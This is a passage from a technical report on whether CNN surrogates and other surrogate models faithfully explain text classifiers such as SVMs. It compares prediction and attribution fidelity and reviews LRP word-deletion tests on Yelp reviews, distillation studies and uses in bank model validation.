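Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate missed the parts of the network's function that made the network more accurate than a linear model. That explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the other linear model. If the network's errors had no linear pattern, the best linear fit to its outputs would be the same as the best linear fit to the data. The network probably had systematic errors, which the surrogate copied, or the two linear fits differed in some other way.

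In a second experiment, on California house prices, the network trained only on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in these districts and in the richest tenth. Its typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 smaller in the richest. The same fidelity score can therefore occur whether the surrogate is more or less accurate than the network.

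The Yelp surrogate has no such loss of accuracy, since it makes three fewer errors than the SVM. But 355 of its errors are on reviews that the SVM got right, so its similar accuracy doesn't show that it learned the same patterns.

### Fidelity on which documents?

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) defines fidelity as agreement under a stated distribution of inputs. In the main experiment, a neural network separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger chose 50 locations near the network's decision boundary and fitted a logistic surrogate around each one, using 3,000 random points. Burger then tested each surrogate on another 4,500 points around the same location.

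The study reports the squared difference between the two models' probabilities, along with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared difference) / (reference's squared difference).

The reference always predicts the network's average probability for the points used in fitting. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than the reference.

| Distance from the location | Share of test points | Squared difference | Skill |
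|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall skill of 0.74 mostly reflects points far from the location the surrogate is supposed to explain. Near that location, the skill is only 0.26. Training on the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference (0.1093 against 0.1094 in the innermost region), presumably because a logistic surrogate has a straight boundary and can't follow a curved one, whatever its targets. A CNN is more flexible, so this result is little evidence against training a CNN surrogate on continuous scores.

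The skill score could also use a control CNN as its reference instead of a constant. It would then show the fraction of the control's disagreement with the SVM that imitation removes.

The mix of classes matters too. The Yelp sample is balanced, but real complaints may be rare. Suppose the SVM labels only 5% of reviews bad, while the CNN still agrees on 94.8% of the good labels and 91.0% of the bad ones:

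| Measure | Yelp sample | 5% labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| F1 for bad reviews | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The agreement rate goes up, but the SVM now gives a good label to more than half of the reviews that the CNN labels bad. An F1 of 0.93 on a balanced sample is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate will match a complaint detector that rarely finds a complaint.

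Burger also found that surrogates with nearly equal fidelity can give different explanations. The study fitted linear surrogates to a random forest around each of 250 people in a census dataset, using several ways of sampling similar records. The squared difference between surrogate and forest on held-out people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 for all the methods that resampled or shuffled real records. But shuffling the features changed which one had the largest coefficient for 16% to 20% of the people, and just drawing a new sample changed it for 8%.

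### A checklist

Texts with missing words need a separate check, because explanations are often tested by deleting words. The toy linear SVM and the toy CNN both label "the awful food" a complaint, but when "awful" is deleted, the SVM's score is −0.75 and the CNN's is 0.5, so they disagree. A trained surrogate could also disagree with its SVM on such texts if its transfer set contained only intact reviews.

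A report on a surrogate's prediction fidelity should cover these points:

- Measure agreement on documents that neither model trained on, drawn from the population where the SVM is in use. Klein and colleagues find that with 400 inputs, a 95% confidence interval for error consistency can span 0.2, so a few thousand documents are safer.
- Give the full table of labels and the agreement rate for each class, along with F1 or kappa if one class is rare.
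- Report the share of the SVM's errors that the surrogate repeats, separately for false alarms and missed cases. This needs true labels. With 800 errors, the margin of error on a share of 75% is about 3 percentage points.
- Give the same figures for a control CNN trained on the true labels of the same documents.
- Report agreement and squared differences separately for documents near the SVM's boundary, for example those with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7.
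- Compare long documents with short ones if the surrogate cuts off its input, as the Yelp CNN does after 100 tokens.
- Delete one word, then several, from held-out documents, and measure agreement again on the shortened texts.

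## Whether the surrogate's explanations hold for the SVM

Attribution fidelity is how closely the surrogate's word scores match the effect of those words on the original model. High prediction fidelity doesn't guarantee it, because two models can agree on every label and still rely on different words.

Suppose "cold" and "soup" always occur together in a collection of reviews. An SVM gives a review a score of 1 if it contains "cold" and −1 otherwise. The surrogate gives it a score of 1 if it contains "soup" and −1 otherwise. Their scores are identical on the whole collection. Removing one word from a review that contains both gives these results:

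| Removed word | Fall in the SVM's score | Fall in the surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 2 | 0 |
| soup | 0 | 2 |

A correct explanation of the surrogate gives all the relevance to "soup", which has no effect on the SVM. Measuring agreement on more reviews from the same collection would not reveal this mismatch, but testing a single review of a hot soup would.

Few words always occur together, but many are correlated. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that correlations between variables often lead explanation models to depend on different variables from the original model. Its main example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores and found that race mattered in it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that this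 doesn't show COMPAS uses race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

Two models can make the same predictions on a collection of texts and still reason differently. The two soup models do this on their own collection, although they would disagree on other texts. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) points out that some tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, a perfect surrogate would share the SVM's reasoning. How far a real surrogate departs from its SVM is an empirical question.

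### Removing words from the Yelp reviews

Gholizadeh and Zhou tested their surrogate's explanations on the SVM itself. They averaged each word's LRP score over the bad reviews to rank the vocabulary. For comparison, Gholizadeh and Zhou made a second ranking with sensitivity analysis on the same CNN, and a third by removing words one at a time and recording the change in the SVM's probability of a bad review. They then deleted the top-ranked words from the evaluation reviews and ran the SVM again on the bad ones. The table shows how far the SVM's recall fell, meaning the share of bad reviews that it labels bad:

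| Words removed | LRP on the surrogate | Word removal on the SVM | Sensitivity analysis on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.275 | 0.209 | 0.212 |
| 100 | 0.330 | 0.325 | 0.215 |
| 150 | 0.472 | 0.400 | 0.269 |
| 200 | 0.574 | 0.456 | 0.269 |
| 250 | 0.650 | 0.535 | 0.291 |
| 300 | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.390 |

Deleting 300 words by the LRP ranking reduced the share of bad reviews the SVM detected from 85% to about 15%. Rankings from the training reviews worked almost equally well on the evaluation reviews.

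This is evidence in the surrogate's favour, because if the CNN had relied mostly on words like "soup" in the example, deleting its top words would have had little effect on the SVM. Most studies of surrogates never run the original model on the altered texts.

But the test uses one ranking for the whole dataset, while readers of an explanation usually want to know about one document. A word's high average score can be correct even if its score in a particular review is wrong. The test also covers only bad reviews, so it doesn't check the words that the surrogate treats as praise.

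The test also lacks a control for word frequency. Suppose deleting "inedible" lowers the SVM's score by 1 in each of 20 reviews, while deleting "poor" lowers it by 0.5 in each of 2,000. Ranking by average effect puts "inedible" first, but deleting "poor" can change far more labels. A ranking can therefore do better on this test because its words are more common. Random words with the same frequencies would be a fair control, and 300 common negative words from a sentiment dictionary would be a harder one to beat. If the dictionary did as well as LRP, the result would show only that both models respond to negative words.

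Sensitivity analysis is a weak baseline here because its scores have no sign. Its top 300 words probably include strongly positive words, and deleting those from a negative review doesn't stop the SVM from classifying it as negative.

### Where the two rankings differ

The LRP scores and the SVM's word-removal scores have a correlation of 0.67 on the evaluation reviews, for words that occur at least 20 times. Random variation between samples explains little of the disagreement. The correlation between training and evaluation scores is 0.96 for word removal and 0.90 for LRP, and correcting for this variation raises the 0.67 only to about 0.72.

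These are the 14 words that appear in the top ten of either method, with each method's highest score set to 1:

| Word | Word removal on the SVM | LRP on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| confusing | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| flavorless | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| mediocre | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| poor | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| worse | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| pathetic | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| shitty | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| disappointing | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| crappy | 0.83 | 0.80 |
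| lacking | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| lackluster | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| laid | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| unfortunate | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| outrageous | 0.28 | 0.77 |

Six words appear in both published top-ten lists. ("Laid" should be a seventh, but the SVM's list omits it even though its word-removal score is higher than those of two words listed.) The methods clearly disagree about "outrageous", which scores 0.77 with LRP and 0.28 with word removal, and about "confusing", which scores 0.41 and 0.90. An analyst with only the surrogate would conclude that "outrageous" matters much more than "confusing", while the SVM's own scores give the opposite order.

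It isn't clear that the surrogate causes this disagreement. The comparison changes both the model and the explanation method, and the method alone can make a large difference. LRP and sensitivity analysis scores for the same CNN have a correlation of only 0.36 on the evaluation reviews. Scoring words by removing them one at a time from the CNN's input would separate the two causes. If those scores matched the SVM's, most of the disagreement would come from LRP, and if they didn't, the CNN would be relying on different words from the SVM.

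### Why the surrogate's ranking could beat the SVM's own

It is odd that a ranking from the surrogate does better than one from the SVM itself. If the SVM is linear, its own word-removal scores give the best possible order for a single review, because removing the words with the highest w·x always leaves the lowest average. The SVM's ranking could then do worse only because of how the scores from separate reviews are combined into one list.

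One possible reason is that LRP's list contains more common words. Another is that the word-removal scores measure changes in probability. Suppose a word adds 1 to the SVM's score and a logistic function converts the score to a probability. Removing the word from a review with a score of 5 lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.982. Removing it from a review with a score of 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38, a drop about 22 times as large. Word-removal scores therefore favour words from borderline reviews. LRP starts before the softmax, so it doesn't have this problem.

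The word lists fit this idea fairly well. "Mediocre" seems likely to occur in lukewarm reviews, and "outrageous" in furious ones that the SVM already classifies with high confidence. If the idea is right, LRP's lead should also grow as the test deletes more words and begins to affect the clearly bad reviews. It does grow between 100 and 200 words, but it is also substantial at 50, which the idea doesn't explain. All of this is conjecture, but repeating the word-removal ranking with the SVM's score in place of its probability would test it directly.

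Gholizadeh and Zhou conclude that LRP outperformed the explanation based on word removal. It did on this test, but the result may show only that a list of averaged probability changes is a poor summary of an SVM.

### A perfect surrogate with different word scores

Better training can't remove every difference, because LRP scores depend partly on how a network computes its output. Suppose a review contains "awful" a times and "bland" b times, and a network computes 2a + b. A second network computes max(0, 2a + b + 3) and then subtracts 3. The two networks return the same score for every possible review. For a review with one of each word, the score is 3, but LRP can divide it in different ways:

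| Method | awful | bland |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word, either network | 2 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule with biases separate, either network | 2 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule with biases spread evenly, first network | 2 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule with biases spread evenly, second network | 1.75 | 1.25 |

As You and colleagues point out, leave-one-out scores depend only on what a model computes, so if the surrogate and the SVM agreed perfectly on all possible texts, they would have the same leave-one-out scores. The surrogate's LRP scores might still not describe the SVM, because someone could build an equally perfect surrogate with different LRP scores, as with the product of three numbers in the section on transformers.

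Keeping the biases separate solves this problem, but a relevance score can still mislead about the effect of removing a word. An averaging network could copy the toy linear SVM from earlier sections exactly. In "the awful food", LRP would give "food" a relevance of 0.33, yet removing "food" raises the SVM's score by 0.25, because the other two words have a higher average. LRP still ranks the words correctly, with "awful" first, "food" second and "the" last. Rankings from a good surrogate are therefore safer to use than the size or sign of a single score.

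### Shuffling the words

An SVM on averaged embeddings gives a review the same score whatever the order of its words. A nonlinear SVM can respond to "not" and "disappointed" occurring in the same review, but not to one coming just before the other. Any part of a surrogate's explanation that depends on word order therefore can't describe the SVM.

Shuffling a document's words exposes this. The toy CNN had no training on the SVM's outputs, so it shows the effect in an extreme form:

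| Order | SVM score | CNN score | the | awful | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the awful food | 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| the food awful | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| awful the food | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | −1 |
| awful food the | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| food the awful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 2 |
| food awful the | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The last three columns contain LRP scores from the epsilon rule. The relevance of "awful" ranges from −2 to 4, although its effect on the SVM is the same in every row.

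To run this test on a real surrogate, one would shuffle each of a few hundred held-out reviews perhaps 20 times and record how much each word's relevance varies. If this variation is large compared with the differences in relevance between words, the ranking depends heavily on word order. Shuffled text is strange input for a CNN trained only on ordinary sentences, so swapping a few neighbouring words is a useful milder test. A surrogate trained on shuffled reviews should pass both tests.

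Passing this test isn't enough. The surrogate that relied on "soup" would pass because it ignores word order completely. Averaging the relevance over many shuffles helps only partly. In the toy example, it correctly ranks "awful" first but gives "the" and "food" positive scores, even though removing either word raises the SVM's score.

The same argument limits what we can learn about the SVM from a surrogate's phrases. Gholizadeh and Zhou added up the LRP scores of neighbouring words and found "not disappointed" and "not been disappointed" among the phrases that counted most toward a bad review. They attribute this to the strong effects of the single words. If the word scores describe the SVM, their sum can too, but a score that treats the phrase as an ordered unit cannot.

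### Language models that agree on answers

*Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of large language models, measures the difference between agreeing on answers and agreeing on reasons. Researchers often study an open model because they can't see inside a closed one, and Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked when the results carry over. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families at three levels:

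- Prediction fidelity compares the models' outputs, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers.
- Attribution fidelity compares how much those outputs change when the same piece of text is missing.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside the models, such as where their attention goes.

Each level uses r², the squared correlation between two models' values. The main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a collection of true-or-false questions about short passages. These are medians over the 55 pairs of models:

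| Questions and removed text | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All questions, single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Both models right, answer true, sentences | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer false, sentences | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In the first two rows, models agree much more on answers than on which text affects those answers. Noise doesn't explain the gap, because repeated runs of the same models show that an r² of at least 0.91 is possible. The last two rows show that much of the agreement on answers comes from both models separating true statements from false ones. Among questions that have the same correct answer and that both models get right, the models agree more on the effects of sentences than on how confident to be. So attribution fidelity is not always lower than output fidelity.

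The single-word figure, 0.168, is the most relevant to a text classifier, and it is low. But nobody trained these models to imitate each other, and answering questions about a passage is harder than recognizing a complaint. A CNN trained on an SVM's scores could do much better, so this figure gives a reason to measure the CNN's attribution fidelity but doesn't estimate it.

The study also found that pairs with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Choosing the candidate surrogate whose predictions best match the SVM's is therefore a sensible start. Similar attention patterns were a much worse guide to attribution fidelity. Attention patterns had a median r² of 0.904 between open models, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions.

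Agreement also varied a lot between documents. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to find the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer. Qwen found the right sentence 82% of the time on the one-third of questions where its own answer depended most on a single sentence, and 47% of the time on the rest. Simply choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time on that same third. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions where the two models relied on the same sentence.

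The results on errors matter most for model validation. On the same third of questions, where Qwen relied most on one sentence, Qwen and a closed model shared a top sentence 66% to 80% of the time when both gave the same wrong answer, and 40% to 49% of the time when only the closed model was wrong. The Yelp surrogate repeats only about three quarters of the SVM's errors, so its explanations of the other errors are especially suspect.

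### Explanations after distillation

Distillation studies are closer to the surrogate case because one model learns from the other. They all use images, but some of their results are encouraging. Ojha and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM maps of a teacher, a student that imitated it and a student that trained independently. On 5,000 test images, the imitating student's map was closer to the teacher's clearly more than half the time. When they compared two independent students with different random starting weights, each was closer about half the time, as expected. So imitating outputs does move explanations toward the teacher's. The test doesn't show that the explanations end up close, and both teacher–student pairs used similar architectures.

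The LRP comparison by Chormai and colleagues is the most relevant here. They divided photographs of wading birds into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and correlated the patches' relevance scores for teacher and student. The student trained with their own method, SubDistill, followed the teacher's maps most closely. SubDistill also matches the relevant parts of the teacher's internal layers. In some images, only the SubDistill student kept the teacher's focus on the bird's head and beak. They found the same ranking with integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values, so it doesn't depend on LRP.

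The students also differed in accuracy, which makes the cause harder to identify. With 80% of the training data, the output-only student reached 90.8% and the SubDistill student 93.6%, compared with 98.0% for the teacher. With 25%, they reached 83.5% and 89.7%. Part of the mismatch in the maps may come from worse imitation of the teacher's outputs. If so, a surrogate trained on a very large transfer set could avoid much of it.

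Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, provide a more troubling result. They trained four kinds of student with three different teachers and computed Guided Grad-CAM, a fine-grained map of the pixels that support a class. They then measured how much of each map's relevance fell inside the outline of the object:

| Teacher | Teacher itself | ResNet-34 student | EfficientNet-B0 student | MobileNetV4 student | ViT-S student |
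|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.159 | 0.069 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.339 | 0.185 | 0.060 | 0.125 | 0.087 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.045 | 0.187 | 0.059 | 0.123 | 0.084 |
| ViT-L | 0.032 | 0.183 | 0.060 | 0.123 | 0.032 |

The three teachers range from 0.032 to 0.339, but all three ResNet-34 students fall between 0.183 and 0.187. The other two convolutional students show the same pattern. Their fine-grained explanations seem to depend on the student's architecture and hardly at all on its teacher. ViT-S, a small transformer, instead matched the large transformer that taught it.

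Czufarow and Babin treat a lower share as a loss of interpretability because they compare the maps with the objects, not with the teacher's maps. A surrogate's maps should match its teacher's, so the drop from 0.069 to 0.032 in the ViT-S student could be a sign of faithful imitation. However, even equal shares wouldn't prove that the maps are alike. The students also started from trained weights and trained for only 15 more epochs, so the teachers may have had little influence on them.

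Coarse maps deteriorated less than fine-grained ones. In five further runs with a ResNet-152 teacher and a ResNet-34 student, the share of ordinary Grad-CAM relevance inside the object changed by between −16% and +6%, while the fine-grained share always fell, by 8% to 21%. By loose analogy, a surrogate for a text classifier might find the sentence that matters to an SVM more reliably than the word. No one has tested this for an SVM and a CNN, whose architectures differ more than those of any pair that matched well here.

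### A test for single documents

The Yelp test can be adapted to single documents by deleting the word with the surrogate's highest LRP score from each held-out review and letting the SVM score what remains. The same can be done with the top three, five and ten words. For a review that the SVM labels good, the test is whether the score rises after deleting the words with the most negative relevance. An SVM on averaged embeddings averages whatever words remain, so a review with a few words missing is less unusual for it than for a CNN.

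The fall in the SVM's score f needs two reference points. One is the average fall after deleting the same number of random words, preferably words that are about as common as the ones the surrogate chose. The other is the fall after deleting words in the order of the SVM's own word-removal scores. They give

recovered share = (surrogate's fall − random fall) / (SVM's own fall − random fall),

with each fall averaged over all the test documents before dividing. A value of 0 means that the surrogate's ranking is no better than random, and 1 means that it is as good as the SVM's own.

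In "the awful food", the toy CNN ranks "awful" and "food" equally at the top. Deleting "awful" lowers the SVM's score by 1.25, while deleting "food" raises it by 0.25, so breaking the tie at random lowers the score by 0.5 on average. Deleting a random word produces an average fall of 0, and deleting the SVM's own top word produces a fall of 1.25, so the recovered share is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The correlation between the three LRP scores and the SVM's word-removal effects is 0.76, which looks much better even though "food", one of the CNN's two top words, has the opposite effect on the SVM. Both numbers are worth reporting, along with how often deleting the surrogate's top word moves the SVM's score in the wrong direction.

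A CNN trained on the star ratings would be a useful control here too. If deleting its top words lowers the SVM's score as much as deleting the surrogate's does, the surrogate's explanations contain nothing specific to this SVM. The results should also be reported separately for reviews where the surrogate repeats an SVM error, reviews where it doesn't, and reviews that both models classify correctly.

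For 500 reviews of 100 words each, finding the SVM's own rankings takes about 50,000 evaluations, few enough to run before anyone relies on the surrogate. If the SVM returns only labels, one can count how many labels change after deleting the surrogate's top words and compare this with the number that change after random deletions. This test needs more documents and works best on those near the SVM's boundary, where deleting a few words can change the label.

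## Using word scores to find faults in a classifier

Word scores that have passed such tests can help people see why a classifier makes mistakes. People usually start with a single document, colouring words red if they raised the classifier's score and blue if they lowered it. Arras and colleagues scale the colours separately for each document, so its strongest word always gets the deepest shade. "Spacecraft" had a relevance of 11.0 in one newsgroup post, but the top word in a post where no word scored above 0.2 would look just as strong, so printing the scores beside the text helps.

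A coloured document explains only one decision. A word that misleads the classifier in hundreds of documents is quicker to find in a ranked list of words for the whole collection.

### From scores to a ranked list

For the Yelp reviews, Gholizadeh and Zhou ranked words by their average score, with a minimum count of 20. They could also have added up each word's scores or taken its highest one, and these choices can put completely different words at the top. Suppose four words have these scores in a collection of complaints:

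| Word | Reviews | Average | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.5 |
| rude | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 1.4 |
| gristle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |

"Gristle" has the highest average, but it occurs in only one review. A minimum count of 20 removes it and leaves "rude" in first place. The sum is the average times the number of reviews containing the word, so it favours "food", which hardly affects any single review. The maximum favours "Tuesday" because it scored 3 in one review, although it scored zero in the other 29.

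The average is the natural choice for summarizing what the classifier treats as a complaint. The maximum is useful alongside it for finding unusual decisions, and the sum is better for finding a common word that pushes many scores slightly in the wrong direction.

A minimum count of 20 still leaves a lot of noise. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of 1, its average over 20 reviews has a standard error of 0.22. Among 1,000 such words with no real effect, the highest average would be around 0.7 by chance. With 500 reviews per word, it would be around 0.14. Words just above the minimum count therefore tend to be overrepresented at the top of the list. A simple safeguard is to split the documents in half, rank the words in each half and keep those near the top of both.

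A list computed from bad reviews can miss a word that mainly causes false alarms, because false alarms occur in good reviews. A separate list for the false alarms would be more likely to include it. Averages can also hide a word whose scores cancel out, such as "cheap" if it counts as praise in half the reviews and as a complaint in the other half.

### Two newsgroup classifiers with almost the same accuracy

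The newsgroup SVM and the best CNN differ in accuracy by only about seven of the 7,532 test posts, but their word lists differ much more. For medicine, the CNN's list begins with "symptoms" and "treatments", while the SVM's has "she" in 20th place. For space, the SVM's list includes "pat" in 7th place, "henry" in 13th and "nicho" in 20th.

"She" appears in the ranking because of a single post. This is partly a result of ranking words by their highest single score, since an average over posts would probably have left it out.

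The names are a more serious problem. "Henry" occurs 201 times in the training posts, and 79.1% of those occurrences are in posts about space, one of twenty topics. "Pat" occurs in 16 topics, but 54.1% of its occurrences are in posts about space. "Nicho" occurs in nine training posts, all about space, and its rarity gives it a high TF-IDF weight. The names presumably come from signatures and quoted replies, since Arras and colleagues had removed the headers.

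In this collection, the names are good evidence of the topic, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The test posts were written later than the training posts, but the same names still occur in them. The SVM would lose this evidence once those people stopped posting, and a medical question signed by Henry would get a higher score for the space topic than it should.

Some of the CNN's top words don't occur in any training post, and it recognizes them by their embeddings. This is usually an advantage, but a CNN that had wrongly learned to rely on one name might also respond to other names with similar embeddings.

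Arras and colleagues also coloured the words in a post about space to show which counted for and against medicine. With the SVM, "sickness", "mental" and "distress" counted against medicine, while "the", "is" and "of" were among the highly relevant words. Some of this may come from each word's equal share of the bias, which is probably negative because 19 out of 20 posts aren't about medicine. Leaving out the bias would show whether "sickness" itself counts as evidence against medicine in the SVM.

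They conclude that, subjectively, the CNN is better at identifying relevant words. That may be true, but a list can look sensible without showing which words the classifier relied on. Readers expect to see "orbit" in a list for space, and it would also appear in a list of words that are more common in posts about space, which can be made without a classifier. The SVM's list looks less sensible, but it is more certain to be faithful because a linear score is exactly the sum of one term per word and a bias. An explanation that replaced "henry" with "rocket" would look better and hide a real fault in the classifier.

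### A source tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to find a similar fault in an image classifier. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They compared an SVM on Fisher vectors with a deep neural network, using a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models recognized horses accurately, but for some horse pictures the SVM's relevance was concentrated on a tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

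The researchers then edited the pictures to test this. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the SVM's evidence for a horse but hardly affected the neural network. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the SVM's label from car to horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the coloured pictures alone. The newsgroup SVM could be tested in the same way, by replacing "henry" with another name and seeing whether the predicted topic changes.

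LRP ran directly on the SVM here, without a surrogate. An explanation of the neural network would not have revealed the tag, even though the network recognized horses just as well. A network trained to imitate the SVM might also have learned to use the tag, but someone would have had to check whether it did.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search by grouping pictures with similar relevance maps. The horse pictures formed four groups, with the relevance on horses and riders, on hurdles and other riding scenery, on tags in upright pictures, or on tags in wide pictures. The grouping also exposed a fault in the neural network that they had missed when looking through the maps by hand. The network partly recognized aeroplanes by the padding that the software had added at the edges of the pictures. Grouping documents by their word scores might similarly reveal a cue that matters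 to a text classifier in only a fifth of the documents, which an average over the whole collection would dilute.

### Errors in the Yelp reviews

Gholizadeh and Zhou print ten reviews that the SVM misclassified. The first five in this table are good reviews that it labelled bad, and the other five are bad reviews that it labelled good. The SVM and CNN columns give each model's probability of a bad review. The last column lists any word from the SVM's own top ten by word removal:

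| Excerpt | Stars | SVM | CNN | Top-ten word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never had a bad meal or poor service" | 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | poor |
| "Delicious crappy for you food" | 5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | crappy |
| "Great food nice people and mediocre service" | 4 | 0.95 | 0.89 | mediocre |
| "Not bad Had better had worse" | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | worse |
| "Wonderful Wonderful wonderful" | 5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | none |
| "the lack of sauce is disappointing" | 2 | 0.32 | 0.70 | disappointing |
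| "Food was meh" | 2 | 0.44 | 0.19 | none |
| "mediocre at best" | 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | mediocre |
| "the service was pretty lackluster" | 2 | 0.16 | 0.06 | lackluster |
| "the cake texture was like cardboard" | 2 | 0.14 | 0.10 | none |

They attribute several of the false alarms to negation. In the first review, "never" reverses the meaning of "bad" and "poor", but all three words tend to occur in bad reviews. The coloured text they use to examine such errors comes from the CNN, so on its own it shows only how the words affected the CNN's output. The SVM's word-removal scores support part of their account, since four of the five false alarms contain one of its strongest complaint words. But those scores are averages over bad reviews, so confirming that "poor" caused the error in the first review would require deleting the word from that review and running the SVM again.

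Gholizadeh and Zhou suggest that a classifier needs many examples to learn such combinations. But this SVM ignores word order, so it could not learn which word "never" refers to from any amount of data. It would need a different input, such as one with separate features for two-word phrases.

"Not disappointed" and similar phrases rank high among those for bad reviews, but this ranking comes from the CNN's word scores, so it is a finding about the surrogate. The SVM labelled most of the reviews containing these phrases as good. Gholizadeh and Zhou suggest that other phrases in those reviews outweighed the negative ones. The negative phrases may also count for less in the SVM than in the CNN. Deleting "not disappointed" from these reviews would show whether the SVM has the same fault, because its complaint score would fall if it did.

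The CNN could in principle have learned that "not disappointed" is praise, but training it to imitate the SVM did little to teach it this. A high complaint score for the phrase may therefore mean that the CNN imitated the SVM well.

All five missed complaints are two-star reviews, and most mix praise with criticism. Gholizadeh and Zhou attribute the misses to positive remarks about parts of the visit, such as crisp vegetables or friendly service. Averaging may also contribute. The four-star review with "mediocre service" and the two-star review with "mediocre at best" both contain "great", but "mediocre" is one of 12 words averaged in the first and one of 31 in the second, so the other words have more influence in the second. Deleting neutral words from the longer review would show whether its length made a difference.

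The CNN's word scores can't explain the SVM's errors on "Wonderful Wonderful wonderful" and the review about the sauce, because the CNN labels both correctly.

### Six common faults

Gholizadeh and Zhou also list six common problems with text classifiers. Word scores reveal some of them well but can miss others completely.

Words without an embedding are the hardest to spot in coloured text. If the software gives them zero vectors, gradient times input assigns them a relevance of exactly zero, so they look like unimportant words. Many are spelling errors or foreign words, and foreign words tend to occur together in the same documents. A better check is to count these words in each document and compare the classifier's accuracy on documents with many and with few.

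Boilerplate can also be hard to spot in a ranked list of word scores. If a 40-word disclaimer at the end of an email adds 2 to the complaint score, each word may get only about 0.05, too little to rank high. Adding up the scores over the whole passage would reveal the problem, as would deleting the passage and running the classifier again. Gholizadeh and Zhou recommend removing such text before training.

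Proper names are easier to spot in a ranked list. The name of a chief executive might predict complaints during a scandal but not a year later. If nobody can justify the connection, or it is likely to change, Gholizadeh and Zhou advise removing the name and retraining the classifier.

Testing for negation requires pairs of sentences, such as "the service was poor" and "the service was never poor". The complaint score should be clearly lower for the second. Testing for sarcasm and idioms also requires handwritten examples. In the Dairy Queen review from the table, "crappy for you food" is affectionate, which a list of single words can't show.

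Some words act as proxies for the writer's gender, race or age. A list of words ranked by score may reveal an obvious proxy, but hundreds of weak ones can have a large combined effect even if none ranks near the top. A list with no obvious proxies is therefore poor evidence that the classifier is fair. If the writers' gender, race or age is known, comparing the rates of false alarms and missed complaints between groups tests fairness more directly.

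Finally, the labels may be unreliable. "Not bad Had better had worse" came with four stars and "Not bad but not great" with two, although the two reviewers sound about equally satisfied. The SVM got both wrong. Word scores can show which words led to each decision, but not whether the classifier or the label is at fault. An easy way to find out is to have a second person rate the reviews where the classifier's confident prediction differs from the label.

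### Model validation in banks

Gholizadeh and Zhou ran the same analysis on customer complaints at their bank but published only the Yelp version, for confidentiality reasons. Banks use text classifiers to find complaints and monitor communications, and model validators check whether these classifiers are sound. The study cites SR 11-7, US guidance from 2011, under which validators assessed the choice of variables and how they affected a model's outputs. In a text classifier the variables are words or numbers derived from words, so word scores are one way to assess them.

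On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still includes conceptual soundness as part of validation. Validators assess and document a model's design, assumptions, data and testing. Evaluating the underlying theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. Word scores fit under interpretability measures, but the guidance doesn't require them or recommend any particular method.

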